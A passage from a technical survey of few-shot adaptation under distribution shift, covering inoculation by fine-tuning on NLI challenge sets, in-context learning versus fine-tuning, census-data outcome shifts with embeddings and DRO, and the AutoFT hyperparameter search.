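Their own method gives more trainable weights to the parts of the model that seem to need more, and it reached 73.4%. It estimates that need from ten unlabelled target observations and a stored summary of the source data, without the target labels that Lee and colleagues used to choose a layer. The training demonstrations still come from the target.

On a real robot arm, Syed and colleagues collected 20 examples for each shift. When instructions were rephrased, their selective method succeeded in 21 of 30 attempts, one fewer than full fine-tuning, while training 0.04% as many weights. Full fine-tuning transferred poorly to a second scene without further training. When lighting had changed, its successes fell from 25 to 9 of 30, while the selective method's fell from 27 to 23. However, every method trained for ten passes through the data, and full fine-tuning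 might have transferred better if it had stopped earlier. When an obstacle partly hid the object, no part of the network stood out, and the choice of which part to train made no significant difference.

Partial tuning is also sometimes less accurate than full fine-tuning. *How Does Distribution Shift Shape Pretraining Gains in Neural PDE Surrogates?* (2026) studies networks that approximate physics simulations. With 1,000 target samples, retraining only the normalisation layers and the head was no better than training a new network from scratch. On one target, full fine-tuning had an error of 0.0387, compared with 0.0412 for freezing the network and training small added modules.

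Having 1,000 examples is not always enough to retrain every layer. *DINOv3 Beats Specialized Detectors* (2026) trained two pretrained image networks to find edited regions in pictures, using 5,123 training images. Full fine-tuning became unstable, and LoRA was more stable.

A developer may not need to retrain the early or middle layers to benefit from them. In *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026), linear probes on the final layer of a pretrained vision transformer worked well when the new data resembled the pretraining data. Probes on intermediate layers became more useful as the data became less similar. Few-shot heads such as Project and Probe could also start from intermediate layers, though the developer would have one more setting to choose.

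## Language models and challenge tests repaired with about 100 examples

A few target labels can also help researchers find out why a model fails. Researchers often test text models with a *challenge test*, a set of examples aimed at one suspected weakness, such as confusion over negation. Here, the challenge test is the target distribution. If a model scores badly on it, the source data may have had too few such examples, or the model may be unable to learn from them. Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, try to distinguish these two causes by training the model on a few labelled challenge examples and testing it again.

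### Three outcomes of inoculation

Most of their tests involve *natural language inference*. The model takes two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and classifies the hypothesis as entailed by the premise, contradicted by it or neither ("neutral"). The source data are several hundred thousand labelled pairs from MultiNLI, which Kirichenko and colleagues also used. Naik and colleagues had made the challenge tests, mostly by altering MultiNLI pairs automatically.

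Liu and colleagues first measure a trained model's accuracy on the source test, $A_S$, and on the challenge test, $A_T$. They then continue training on up to 1,000 challenge examples, stop when accuracy on held-out source examples has not improved for five passes through the data, and measure both accuracies again. If accuracy on the challenge test is now $A_T'$, training has closed this share of the gap:

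$$\frac{A_T' - A_T}{A_S - A_T}.$$

If the gap closes and source accuracy stays high, Liu and colleagues conclude that the source data lacked variety. If neither accuracy changes, they attribute the failure to the model. If source accuracy falls, usually while the gap closes, the challenge examples must conflict with the source data in some way.

They tried this on two inference models, ESIM and decomposable attention, and two reading-comprehension models, BiDAF and QANet. All four predate large language models.

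| Challenge test | What is different | Effect of training on challenge examples |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | "and true is true" follows the hypothesis | 100 examples close over 90% of the gap (ESIM), source accuracy holds |
| Negation | "and false is not true" follows the hypothesis | 100 examples close over 90% of the gap (ESIM), source accuracy holds |
| Spelling errors | a word is misspelled | little change in either accuracy |
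| Length mismatch | "and true is true" follows the premise five times | little change in either accuracy |
| Numerical reasoning | the answer depends on comparing quantities | 100 examples (ESIM) or 750 (decomposable attention) close the gap, source accuracy falls substantially |
| Adversarial SQuAD | a misleading sentence follows the passage | 400 examples close about 60% of the gap (BiDAF), source score falls by 7% |

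Negation words are a spurious sign of contradiction in MultiNLI. In the negation challenge test, every hypothesis ends with the same phrase containing "not", whatever its label, so a hundred examples are enough for a model to learn that the phrase doesn't affect the label. But a model can pass the test by ignoring only that exact phrase, and it may still overreact to other negations.

The two tests on which scores barely changed are harder to interpret. ESIM had lost only 2.5 points on length mismatch, so there was little to repair. For spelling errors, Liu and colleagues tried a version of ESIM that also reads words letter by letter, but it did no better. They take this as a weakness of the model, but a thousand examples may have been too few.

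Liu and colleagues also chose the learning rate by accuracy on the challenge test itself, so they used more target labels than the table shows.

### A numerical test that needs no arithmetic

The numerical reasoning test has pairs such as a premise about 350 pounds of cement and a hypothesis about "less than 750 pounds". It seemed unlikely that ESIM had learned arithmetic from 100 examples, so Liu and colleagues looked for shortcuts in the data. They found that three rules, applied in order, classify 6,233 of the 7,596 pairs correctly, or 82%:

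1. If neither sentence contains "more than" or "less than", answer "contradiction". This is right for all 1,235 such pairs.
2. If the hypothesis contains either phrase, answer "neutral". This is right for 2,532 of 2,664 pairs.
3. Otherwise, answer "entailment". This is right for 2,466 of 3,697 pairs.

None of these rules involves comparing two numbers, so the model's high score after training is not evidence that it can reason about quantities. The rules probably also explain the loss of source accuracy, because a hypothesis containing "more than" is often not neutral in ordinary text.

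### Where the misleading sentence stands

SQuAD consists of questions about Wikipedia passages. To make Adversarial SQuAD, Jia and Liang added a sentence to each passage that resembles the question but is about something else. For a question about where Super Bowl 50 took place, for example, the added sentence puts "Champ Bowl 40" in Chicago. The added sentence always comes last, so Liu and colleagues suspected that their models had merely learned to ignore the end of the passage.

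Chen and Tanrikulu (2024), in *Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation*, tested this with ELECTRA-small, a small pretrained language model. They fine-tuned it on SQuAD and trained it further on Adversarial SQuAD. They then tested it on a version with each passage's sentences shuffled and on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. The table gives the percentage of answers that match exactly.

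| Training on challenge examples | SQuAD | Adversarial SQuAD | Adversarial SQuAD, shuffled | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.5 | 63.6 | 61.6 | 42.4 |
| 700 random examples | 76.4 | 74.6 | 67.0 | 40.5 |
| 500 selected examples | 75.8 | 76.9 | 68.2 | 39.6 |

With 700 random examples, the model gained 11 points when the misleading sentence came last but only about 5 when it could be anywhere, so roughly half of the improvement seems to depend on the sentence's position. The rest is more general, though it did not carry over to TriviaQA, where accuracy fell.

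Chen and Tanrikulu recommend the 500 selected examples because they gave a higher score with fewer labels, but selecting them required the correct answers to all 1,787 questions. They trained a model on the whole challenge set for five passes and picked the questions on which the quality of its answers varied most. They also don't say whether they removed the training questions from the test set, so the reported gains may be too high.

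### Follow-ups with BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA

In *Diversify Your Datasets* (2019), Rozen, Shwartz and colleagues repeated the numerical test on BERT, an early pretrained language model, using examples that varied more in wording and numbers. BERT scored 84.7% on MultiNLI but 39.8% on these examples. After training on about 10,000 of them, it seemed to have learned the task, but its MultiNLI score fell by up to 6.5%.

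They then trained BERT on numbers from 30 to 49 and tested it on that range and others. Accuracy was much higher on the training range. On numbers from 60 to 79 or 200 to 299, accuracy stayed below 70% even after 20,000 training examples. Rozen and colleagues suggest that BERT had mostly memorised which number in a pair is larger. That would be feasible because twenty numbers form only 400 ordered pairs, so 20,000 examples would show each pair about fifty times.

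In the same study, BERT gave more encouraging results when trained to recognise that "I baked him a cake" entails "I baked a cake for him", but that dropping the cake changes the meaning. Before extra training, it answered "entailment" nearly every time. With 4,000 examples, it got about 90% of the contradictions right and lost only about 2% on MultiNLI. The improvement carried over to verbs not in the training examples, but less well from simple sentences to complex ones.

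Only a test that differs from the repair data in a known way can reveal this kind of failure. Testing on a random held-out part of the challenge set does not reveal it, because the shortcut works there too.

Gupta, Bhat and colleagues (2021), in *Is My Model Using the Right Evidence?*, had less success with RoBERTa-large, a stronger relative of BERT. Their model decides whether a Wikipedia fact table supports a sentence. They changed details in the sentences, such as an album's length, to flip the correct answer. Training on 100 altered examples raised accuracy on the flipped sentences from 51.5% to 57.9% but lowered accuracy on the original test from 74.9% to 67.4%. Training on 300 examples gave about the same results.

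The mix of labels in the extra training data may have caused much of that loss. Gupta and colleagues altered only sentences that the table entails or contradicts, so the extra training data had no neutral examples. On the unaltered versions of these sentences, accuracy fell by less than a point, which suggests that most of the seven-point loss came from neutral sentences. Liu and colleagues had warned that a skewed mix of labels makes a model favour the common ones. However, when Gupta and colleagues altered the tables instead of the sentences, accuracy fell by six points on entailed and contradicted pairs too.

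Fine-tuning can repair a model without much loss of accuracy on ordinary examples. In *Unpacking the Resilience of SNLI Contradiction Examples to Attacks*, Verma and Agarwal (2024) put one misleading word, such as "nobody" or "cats", in front of each hypothesis. This cut ELECTRA-small's accuracy on entailed pairs from 90.2% to 25.8%. After fine-tuning on 3,000 pairs with such words and 3,000 ordinary ones, the model reached 90.1% with the misleading words and 88.9% without them. The ordinary pairs probably helped preserve accuracy on examples without the added words.

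Six thousand examples are a lot for few-shot adaptation, but they take almost no effort to produce here. Adding a meaningless word does not change the correct answer, so anyone can turn labelled source pairs into labelled target pairs automatically. The same method works for the phrases added in the word overlap and negation tests, but not for slides from a new hospital.

### When lost source accuracy matters

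The loss of source accuracy resembles the forgetting in the small linear network above, where fitting two target examples made a previously correct answer wrong. The loss matters little if the developer can keep the old model for the old distribution. For example, a hospital knows which slides are its own and can use the adapted model only for those.

Often one model has to handle both kinds of input. Suppose adaptation gains $G$ points on the target and loses $L$ points on the source, and a share $\pi$ of future inputs come from the target. Average accuracy improves only if

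$$\pi > \frac{L}{G+L}.$$

In Chen and Tanrikulu's experiment with 700 random examples, $G$ was 11.0 and $L$ was 2.2, so adaptation helps overall if more than about one passage in six contains such a misleading sentence. For Gupta and colleagues' flipped sentences, $G$ was 6.4 and $L$ was 7.4, so adaptation helps overall only if more than half of all inputs are flipped sentences.

### Labelled examples in the prompt

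Large language models can adapt without any change to their weights. The user writes a few labelled examples into the prompt and puts the new input after them, and the model continues the text with a label. This is *in-context learning*. If $\theta$ stands for the weights and $(x_1, y_1), \dots, (x_k, y_k)$ for the examples, the model predicts

$$\hat y = \arg\max_y\; p_\theta(y \mid x_1, y_1, \dots, x_k, y_k, x).$$

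Fine-tuning uses the same examples to change $\theta$ and then predicts from $x$ alone. For a yes-or-no question, both methods can compare the probabilities the model gives the words "Yes" and "No".

Putting examples in the prompt doesn't change the model's weights, so removing the examples restores the original model and its source accuracy. One model can also serve several targets at once. For example, the two sites described at the start need opposite answers for identical cases, and each could put its own labelled cases in the prompt.

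The examples make every query longer, however. With 16 examples as long as the new input, the model has to read 17 times as much text each time. Results also depend heavily on the wording and order of the examples. (A developer can avoid long prompts and still leave the weights alone by training a small classifier on the model's embeddings, as some do with tables.)

### The same models and examples for both methods

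Several early studies found that in-context learning holds up better than fine-tuning under distribution shift. But they often compared very different models, such as GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) using in-context learning and a fine-tuned RoBERTa (350 million). *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning* (Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues, 2023) compared the two methods on the same models, mainly OPT models with 125 million to 30 billion parameters, using the same 16 labelled examples.

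The 16 examples came from MultiNLI or RTE, a smaller inference dataset. The shifted test was part of HANS, in which the hypothesis reuses words from the premise whether or not the premise entails it. For instance, "the judge thanked the lawyer" does not entail "the lawyer thanked the judge". A model that answers "entailment" whenever the words match does no better than guessing. None of the examples came from HANS, so this is a zero-shot evaluation with few source labels.

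The table shows fine-tuning's lead on HANS in points, averaged over ten sets of examples. Mosbach and colleagues used source accuracy to decide when to stop fine-tuning.

| OPT model | Examples from RTE | Examples from MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|
| 6.7 billion parameters | 12 | 9 |
| 13 billion | 11 | 8 |
| 30 billion | −2 | 0 |

Fine-tuning was clearly better than in-context learning at the two middle sizes and about equal at 30 billion parameters. Mosbach and colleagues conclude that it is also better with the largest model, but this conclusion seems to depend on results where they chose the stopping point by accuracy on HANS itself. They found that 50 labelled HANS examples would be enough to choose the stopping point this way. With the Pythia models, fine-tuning on RTE examples was ahead by 8 points at 6.9 billion parameters and by 6 at 12 billion, with the stopping point again chosen by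 source accuracy.

Prompting with examples and fine-tuning were both unreliable. The largest OPT model, prompted with MultiNLI examples, did well on HANS with only four of the ten sets of examples. Fine-tuning improved as the number of examples grew to 128, whereas OPT's prompt could not hold even 32 examples from RTE. That limit is out of date. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies in which hundreds or thousands of examples in the prompt improved results on difficult datasets.

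### Learning an artificial language

Natural text makes such comparisons difficult because a model may have seen the test data in pretraining. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* by using artificial languages. A grammar generates strings of digits by repeatedly replacing symbols with randomly chosen sequences, so one symbol might become either "3 1" or "1 2 3". The researchers gave 18 open models, with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters, the same example strings either in the prompt or as fine-tuning data.

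A model's score is the chance that it assigns a higher probability to a random new valid string than to a random invalid one, which has one digit added, removed or replaced. Guessing gives 0.5. With enough examples, such as 512, every fine-tuned model scored above 0.99. Scores for in-context learning with up to 32 examples varied much more, from an average of 0.59 for the Llama-3 models to 0.78 for the Qwen models. With the same number of examples, fine-tuning was better than in-context learning for most models, but the two were close for Mistral-7B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-2-7B.

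Ghosh and colleagues then changed one to five rules of the grammar and tested the models without first showing them any strings from the new version. The two methods did about equally well, and both did well only when a single rule changed. But when Ghosh and colleagues repeated the earlier comparison on MultiNLI, fine-tuning held up better under distribution shift, as Mosbach and colleagues had found.

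The first of these experiments is closer to few-shot adaptation, because the examples and the test strings come from the same unfamiliar distribution, and its results favour fine-tuning. But it lacks a related source task with plentiful labels, which a tumour detector moving to a new hospital would have. Neither this study nor the one by Mosbach and colleagues combines such a source with a few labelled examples from a shifted target, so neither shows which method a developer in that position should use.

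Ghosh and colleagues trace some of the earlier disagreement to poor fine-tuning. One study that favoured in-context learning had fine-tuned for a single pass through the data, and another for two to five. In Ghosh and colleagues' tests, the median best number of passes was 7.5 for the Llama-2 models and 37 for the Llama-3 models.

In-context learning was also sensitive to the symbols in the strings, doing worst with those that had barely occurred in pretraining, even though the grammar was the same. According to *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025), pretraining on many similar tasks can also produce a specialised form of in-context learning that works only on new tasks of the same kind.

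### Facts that the test turns around

Lampinen and colleagues found that in-context learning has a large advantage over fine-tuning when the test requires a model to use information in a new form. They gave Gemini 1.5 Flash the same data either in the prompt or through fine-tuning. One dataset has 3,600 short descriptions of fictional celebrities. For some celebrities, the name always comes before the description in training, and the test gives the description and asks for the name.

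The model answered correctly nearly every time when the dataset was in its prompt. After ordinary fine-tuning, its accuracy was close to zero, well below the 25% expected from guessing among four names. The fine-tuned model always chose names that had followed a description in training, and the correct names had never appeared in that position.

More varied training text largely fixed this. Lampinen and colleagues had a language model rephrase and reverse each training sentence and draw conclusions from the dataset as a whole, and they added the results to the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning then came close to the accuracy of in-context learning on the celebrities and exceeded it on some other tests. The extra sentences needed no human labels, but someone had to anticipate that the test might reverse the facts.

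The advantage of in-context learning was smaller on a dataset of 2,200 invented articles about 110 categories of animals and objects. The articles sometimes contained other evidence for a reversed fact, and ordinary fine-tuning did better than guessing. When the training data gave only a category's parent category, in-context learning was hardly better than fine-tuning at inferring other facts about the category.

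## Tabular data whose outcomes change, adapted with 32 labels

Tables often lack a column that affects the outcome, so Y|X shifts should be common in them. In these shifts, identical rows need different predictions. Researchers can test this with census data because the same survey covers every US state.

### A missing column in Puerto Rico

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, trained models on data from 20,000 Californians to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, then tested them on data from Puerto Rico. (This is not the Liu team that introduced inoculation.) The dataset, ACS Income, comes from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey and has nine columns, including age, schooling, occupation and hours worked. XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, was 81.7% accurate in California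 but 71.4% in Puerto Rico.

One thing the dataset leaves out is how well a person speaks English. Write $c$ for this missing variable and $x$ for the recorded columns. Then

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_c p(c \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, c),$$

so $p(y \mid x)$ can differ between two places even if $p(y \mid x, c)$ is the same in both.

Suppose that in both California and Puerto Rico, among managers with the same recorded details, 85% of those who speak English well are high earners, compared with 35% of the rest. If 95% of these managers in California speak English well, 82.5% of the California group are high earners. If only 20% of those in Puerto Rico do, 45% of that group are high earners, and the best prediction changes from "yes" to "no". Adding a column for English ability to the table would remove the conflict, because the same two percentages would apply in both places.

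Results on the real data were similar. When Liu and colleagues added the English column from the original survey, the drop in accuracy shrank from 10.3 points to 2.1. But the same column made no significant difference for models moved from California to South Dakota, where XGBoost had lost 9.9 points. Which variable is missing depends on the target, and a developer who can't identify or measure it needs target labels instead.

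### How often the outcome changes

Liu and colleagues used a method called DISDE to estimate how much of a drop comes from a Y|X shift. It compares the two places on the kinds of input that both of them have, using a shared distribution

$$p_{\text{both}}(x) \propto \frac{p_S(x)\,p_T(x)}{p_S(x) + p_T(x)},$$

which is high only where the source and target densities are both high. Let $R_S(x)$ be the model's average error on input $x$ with source labels, and $R_T(x)$ its average error with target labels. The increase in error from source to target is then the sum of three parts:

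$$\big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{both}}[R_S] - \mathbb{E}_S[R_S]\big) + \mathbb{E}_{\text{both}}[R_T - R_S] + \big(\mathbb{E}_T[R_T] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{both}}[R_T]\big).$$

The middle part compares the two places on the same inputs, so it measures the Y|X shift. The other two parts come from the change in inputs. If the outcome also changes for inputs found only in the target, the method counts that change in the last part, because those inputs have no source labels.

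The table gives the results for XGBoost in seven settings. The last column shows how well a straight line predicts target accuracy from source accuracy, across 22 algorithms with 200 configurations each. A value of 1 is a perfect fit.

| Task and shift | Drop in accuracy | Share due to Y\|X shift | Linear fit ($R^2$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| High income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
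| Change of address, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Long taxi ride, New York City to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Public health insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Severe road accident, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
| Public health insurance, New York, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| High income, mostly younger to mostly older Californians | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

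(Liu and colleagues constructed the last shift by sampling different ages, to have one case where only the inputs change.)

On the ImageNet variants, source accuracy predicted accuracy under shift well enough to serve as the baseline for effective robustness. In the tabular data discussed here, it predicts that well only when most of the shift is in the inputs. A developer moving a model from California to Oregon would learn almost nothing about its accuracy in Oregon from its accuracy in California. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) found a linear trend across its 15 tasks, however, so the relationship still holds for some tabular data.

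Liu and colleagues report that a Y|X shift accounted for more than half of the drop in 87% of the 169 source-target pairs where the drop exceeded 8 points. The count of 169 is doubtful because it is also the total number of pairs in their six natural settings, which include New York from 2010 to 2017, where the drop was only 6.4 points. Zeng and colleagues later applied the same method to 7,650 pairs of US states and also found mainly Y|X shifts.

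This evidence is mostly about differences between places. Liu and colleagues also looked at popular benchmarks that train on one demographic group and test on another, such as white men and non-white women. On these benchmarks, a model trained on the source group did nearly as well on the target group as one trained on the target group.

### Why training for the worst case does little

*Distributionally robust optimisation* (DRO) tries to prepare a model for a shift without target data. Ordinary training minimises the average loss $\ell$ on the source distribution. DRO minimises the highest average loss over all distributions $Q$ within some distance $\epsilon$ of the source:

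$$\min_f \;\max_{Q:\; d(Q,\, p_S) \le \epsilon}\; \mathbb{E}_Q\big[\ell(f(X), Y)\big].$$

Group DRO, which did well on Waterbirds, accounts only for changes in the proportions of known groups. Most versions of DRO for tables work without group labels and differ in how they measure the distance $d$. *CVaR-DRO*, for example, minimises the average loss over the fraction $\alpha$ of source rows with the highest loss, so a row's weight can be multiplied by up to $1/\alpha$.

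Suppose every row in a dataset has the same features, and 80% of the people are high earners in the source but only 30% are in the target. To cover the target, CVaR-DRO has to let the weight of the low earners grow from 20% to 70%, so $\alpha$ must be at most $1/3.5$, or about 0.29. But the same $\alpha$ also allows a distribution in which everyone is a high earner. The prediction with the smallest worst-case log loss over all these distributions is 50%, because nothing in the source data shows which way the outcome will move. A majority vote among ten labelled people from the target would correctly identify low earners as the majority about 85% of the time.

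In a real table, the rows with the highest loss may be hard to predict anywhere, in which case giving them more weight does not prepare the model for Puerto Rico. DRO methods were competitive in three of the seven settings above and did worse in the other four. Liu and colleagues chose each method's hyperparameters by source accuracy for this comparison, and the DRO results improved notably when they used target accuracy instead.

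DRO should work better under a subpopulation shift, where every target group already occurs in the source. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) reports scores averaged over five tabular datasets without group labels. An ordinary network had a mean score of 72.1 and a worst-group score of 44.7. The best of three DRO methods raised the worst-group score to 47.8 but lowered the mean to 70.0, and another lowered both. XGBoost with ordinary training had a mean score of 72.9 and a worst-group score of 46.0. *TableShift* likewise reports that robustness methods can narrow the gap between source and target performance while lowering source accuracy.

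### From a census row to an embedding

Zeng and colleagues argue that developers should build models that are easy to adapt, since no model can generalise to a completely unknown place. Their three tasks use American Community Survey data to predict whether a person has a high income, whether a person aged 18 to 35 has moved in the past year (Mobility), and whether a low-income person under 65 has public health insurance (Public Coverage). Each task covers 51 regions, so training in one and testing in another gives $51 \times 50 = 2{,}550$ pairs per task, or 7,650 in total.

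Zeng and colleagues write each row as text, using short sentences such as "The age is 42". The text also names the state and describes the task. A language model whose weights stay fixed throughout, e5-Mistral-7B-Instruct, turns the text into an embedding of 4,096 numbers. They then train a small network, with about 4.5 million weights, to predict the outcome from the embeddings of 20,000 source rows. To adapt the network to a new state, they train it further on 32 labelled rows from that state.

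They conjecture that the language model's general knowledge partly makes up for the missing variables. That knowledge may well help the network treat similar occupations alike, but it cannot indicate how well a particular person speaks English, because two people whose rows produce the same text get the same embedding. The state's name distinguishes Californians from Puerto Ricans, but a network trained only on Californians cannot learn how the outcome depends on the state.

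More plausibly, the embedding helps by making the change between states easier to learn. Suppose moving to the target state lowers everyone's log-odds of a high income by the same amount. Then only one number has to be estimated, and 32 labels give it a standard error of roughly 0.4. That is enough to detect a fall of 1, which turns a 50% chance into 27%. If the change differed for each of twenty occupations, there would be fewer than two labels per occupation on average.

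### Results before and after training on 32 labels

Zeng and colleagues trained 261,000 model configurations with 22 algorithms, including XGBoost and five DRO methods. They scored each model by macro F1, here the average of the F1 scores for "yes" and "no". To compare methods over thousands of pairs, they defined *FractionBest* as the share of pairs in which a method came first, counting only pairs where the best method led the runner-up by more than one point. The table compares the network on embeddings with methods that use the ordinary columns.

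| Task | No training on target labels | Trained on 32 target labels |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 85% | 86% |
| Mobility | 78% | 86% |
| Public Coverage | 45% | 56% |

Without adaptation, the embeddings performed best in most of the clear-cut comparisons on two tasks but in fewer than half on Public Coverage. The 32 labels helped on all three, though barely on Income. FractionBest is the share of clear-cut pairs in which a method came first, not the share that adaptation improved. A method could gain five points in every pair and keep the same FractionBest if it came first in the same pairs as before.

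For each task, Zeng and colleagues looked at the 500 pairs with the strongest Y|X shift. On these pairs, switching from ordinary columns to embeddings raised a network's average F1 score by 2.4 points on Income and 9.9 on Mobility, but lowered it on Public Coverage. Training on 32 labels then raised the Public Coverage average by 5.4 points, from 3.2 below XGBoost to 2.2 above it.

Over all 2,550 Public Coverage pairs, the labels added only 1.2 points on average. The 2,050 pairs with weaker shifts must therefore have gained about 0.2 points on average, and nearly all the benefit went to the worst fifth. A developer needs labels from a new state to tell whether it belongs to that fifth.

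Zeng and colleagues trained the networks, but not the tree ensembles, on target rows, so part of the 2.2-point lead over XGBoost may come from the extra labels and not from the embeddings. Trees can use such rows too, as Liu and colleagues showed by adding 250 Puerto Rican rows to the training data of XGBoost and four other methods.

The 7,650 pairs are also weaker evidence than 7,650 independent pairs would be, because they come from the same 51 regions and a single survey. *Data Curation Matters* (2025) points out that the results rest on one language model, so it is unclear whether others would do as well. *LLM Embeddings for Deep Learning on Tabular Data* (2025) found that, on data without a deliberate shift, such embeddings improved neural networks, but these generally still trailed non-neural models.

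### Four ways to use the 32 labels

Surprisingly, 32 examples can improve a network with 4.5 million weights instead of ruining it, probably in large part because the updates are small. The learning rate was at most $10^{-4}$, at least ten times lower than in source training, and the network made 25 to 100 passes through the 32 rows. If Zeng and colleagues kept the batch size of 128 from source training, each pass was a single update, so the weights could not move far from their source values.

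LoRA did about as well as updating all the weights. Zeng and colleagues also varied the number of labelled target rows used for training, and their conclusions held at every number they tried.

The other two methods give the network a second embedding, $c$, of some text about the state. This might be the "Economy" section of its Wikipedia page or a summary by GPT-4. If $\phi(x)$ is the embedding of the row, the first layer computes

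$$W_x\,\phi(x) + W_c\,c + b.$$

During source training $c$ is the same for every row, so $W_c\,c$ only adds a constant to the intercepts $b$. The network therefore cannot learn how a difference between two economies affects incomes, and another state's text shifts the intercepts by amounts that were never tested in training. Without adaptation, the Wikipedia text helped on Income and hurt on Mobility. When the network also trained on 32 labels, adding the text raised the average score on Public Coverage by 1.4 points.

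*Prefix tuning* freezes the network and uses the 32 labels to adjust $c$, which, by the formula above, changes only the intercepts of the first layer. It did about as well as the other methods on two tasks but several points worse on Public Coverage, where the weights on the columns may have needed to change too.

The fourth method writes the 32 labelled rows as text, embeds that text as $c$, and does no further training. It was comparable to fine-tuning on Income but worse on the other two tasks, and on Mobility it was worse than not adapting. The labelled examples given to the network during source training all came from the source state, so training never required it to use them to tell one state from another.

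Zeng and colleagues also tried in-context learning. They gave GPT-4o mini 32 labelled target rows in its prompt, and gave TabPFN, a model pretrained for tables, 1,024 labelled source rows. The adapted network did significantly better than both. However, GPT-4o mini had no source data and TabPFN had no target rows among its examples, while the network had trained on source and target rows.

### Another 32 labels for choosing the settings

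Every method in this study also used 32 labelled target rows as a validation set. The results for the DRO methods and the networks "without adaptation" are therefore not strictly zero-shot, and the adapted networks used 64 target labels, not 32. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that choosing settings this way is "near-oracle". For the adapted networks, they also used the same validation rows to choose the learning rate and the number of passes in the second round of training.

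The validation sets contained equal numbers of positive and negative cases, which takes more labeling when one outcome is uncommon. If one person in five were positive, finding 16 positives would take about 80 labels.

To check whether the extra labels alone explained the gains, Zeng and colleagues compared using 64 labels for validation with using 32 for validation and 32 for training, on the worst 500 pairs. Splitting the labels was significantly better on Mobility and Public Coverage but only marginally better on Income. So on two of the three tasks, a developer with 32 validation labels benefits more from training on the next 32 than from adding them to the validation set.

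### Pretrained tabular models

TabPFN and similar models apply in-context learning to tables. Their developers typically pretrain a transformer on a very large number of synthetic datasets generated from random causal models. If the user supplies labelled rows only from the source, the model infers how the columns relate to the outcome in the source, but those rows provide no evidence that the relation differs in the target.

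Cheng, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments*, tested TabPFN v2 on data from *TableShift* and from Liu and colleagues' benchmark. Its performance fell substantially when the relation between features and outcome changed. They recommend TabPFN v2 for small, balanced datasets with covariate shift, and tree ensembles for general use. *TabPFN: One Model to Rule Them All?* (2025) found that TabPFN sometimes beats specialised methods under covariate shift.

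Newer models still perform worse under distribution shift. Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, compared nine of them, including four versions of TabPFN, on three *TableShift* datasets. ROC-AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, fell by 0.003 to 0.060 under shift. The largest drops were in predicting high blood lead in children whose households were at a different poverty level from those in the source data. Models that did better on the source data also tended to do better on the target data, and none was clearly more robust than the others.

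These losses look small partly because they are measured in ROC-AUC. A model that overestimates every Puerto Rican's odds of a high income by the same factor still ranks them correctly, so its ROC-AUC may barely fall even when many of its yes-or-no predictions are wrong. The home-loan dataset's source test set has only 278 rows, so each ROC-AUC has a standard error of about 0.03, as large as many of the differences. Loza and colleagues also gave the models only source rows as context, so their results don't show how much a few labelled target rows would help.

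### Choosing which rows to label

Zeng and colleagues drew their labelled rows at random, whereas Liu and colleagues tried to find the rows where a label would be most useful. They trained one model on source data and another on target data, both weighted towards the inputs that the source and target share. They then fitted a shallow decision tree to the difference between the two models' predictions, to identify the groups of people for whom the outcome had changed most. Between California and Puerto Rico, these were mainly graduates in fields such as business and education, which led Liu and colleagues to suspect that language was the reason.

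Adding 250 labelled rows from this group to the training data improved accuracy in Puerto Rico more than adding 250 random ones. But the method needs more than 250 labels, because the search used 4,000 Puerto Rican rows and training the target model requires labels.

*When, Where, How* (2026) studies which rows to label when a pretrained tabular model starts with few labels and gets more in rounds. Picking rows that differ from one another worked best for the first few dozen labels. Picking rows based on the model's own predictions worked better later, once those predictions had become informative. With only 32 labels, a developer would probably do best to spread them over different kinds of people.

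## Using target labels to choose how to fine-tune

The census experiments used half of the 64 labelled rows to choose settings rather than to train the model. A developer could use all the labels to choose settings and train the model on source data alone. The labels would then determine a few settings, such as the learning rate, instead of millions of weights.

*AutoFT* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2024) automates this choice for CLIP, using labels from a shifted distribution that differs from both the source and the final target. For animal pictures, the source images come from one group of cameras, the 1,000 labelled images used to choose settings (the *proxy set*) come from a second, and the test images come from a third.

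### How AutoFT searches for a loss

AutoFT minimises a weighted sum of nine terms on the source data:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{i=1}^{9} w_i\,\mathcal{L}_i .$$

Cross-entropy and the hinge loss both penalise wrong answers, but they differ in how heavily they penalise bad mistakes. A third term is the contrastive loss that FLYP uses, and two more act on the model's confidence. The other four limit the size of the weights or their distance from the pretrained weights, with each quantity measured in two ways. The search picks twelve numbers: the nine coefficients $w_i$, the learning rate, the weight decay (which pulls the weights towards zero) and the random seed.

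1. Draw a value for each of the twelve settings.
2. Fine-tune pretrained CLIP on source data for a few steps (ten on iWildCam and FMoW).
3. Score the result on the proxy set, then discard the model.
4. After 500 such trials, take the best settings, start again from pretrained CLIP, and fine-tune fully on source data. Source accuracy determines when to stop.

The search sorts past trials into better and worse ones, fits a probability distribution to each group, and favours settings that are much more likely under the better group's distribution than under the worse group's. The training loss does not use the proxy images.

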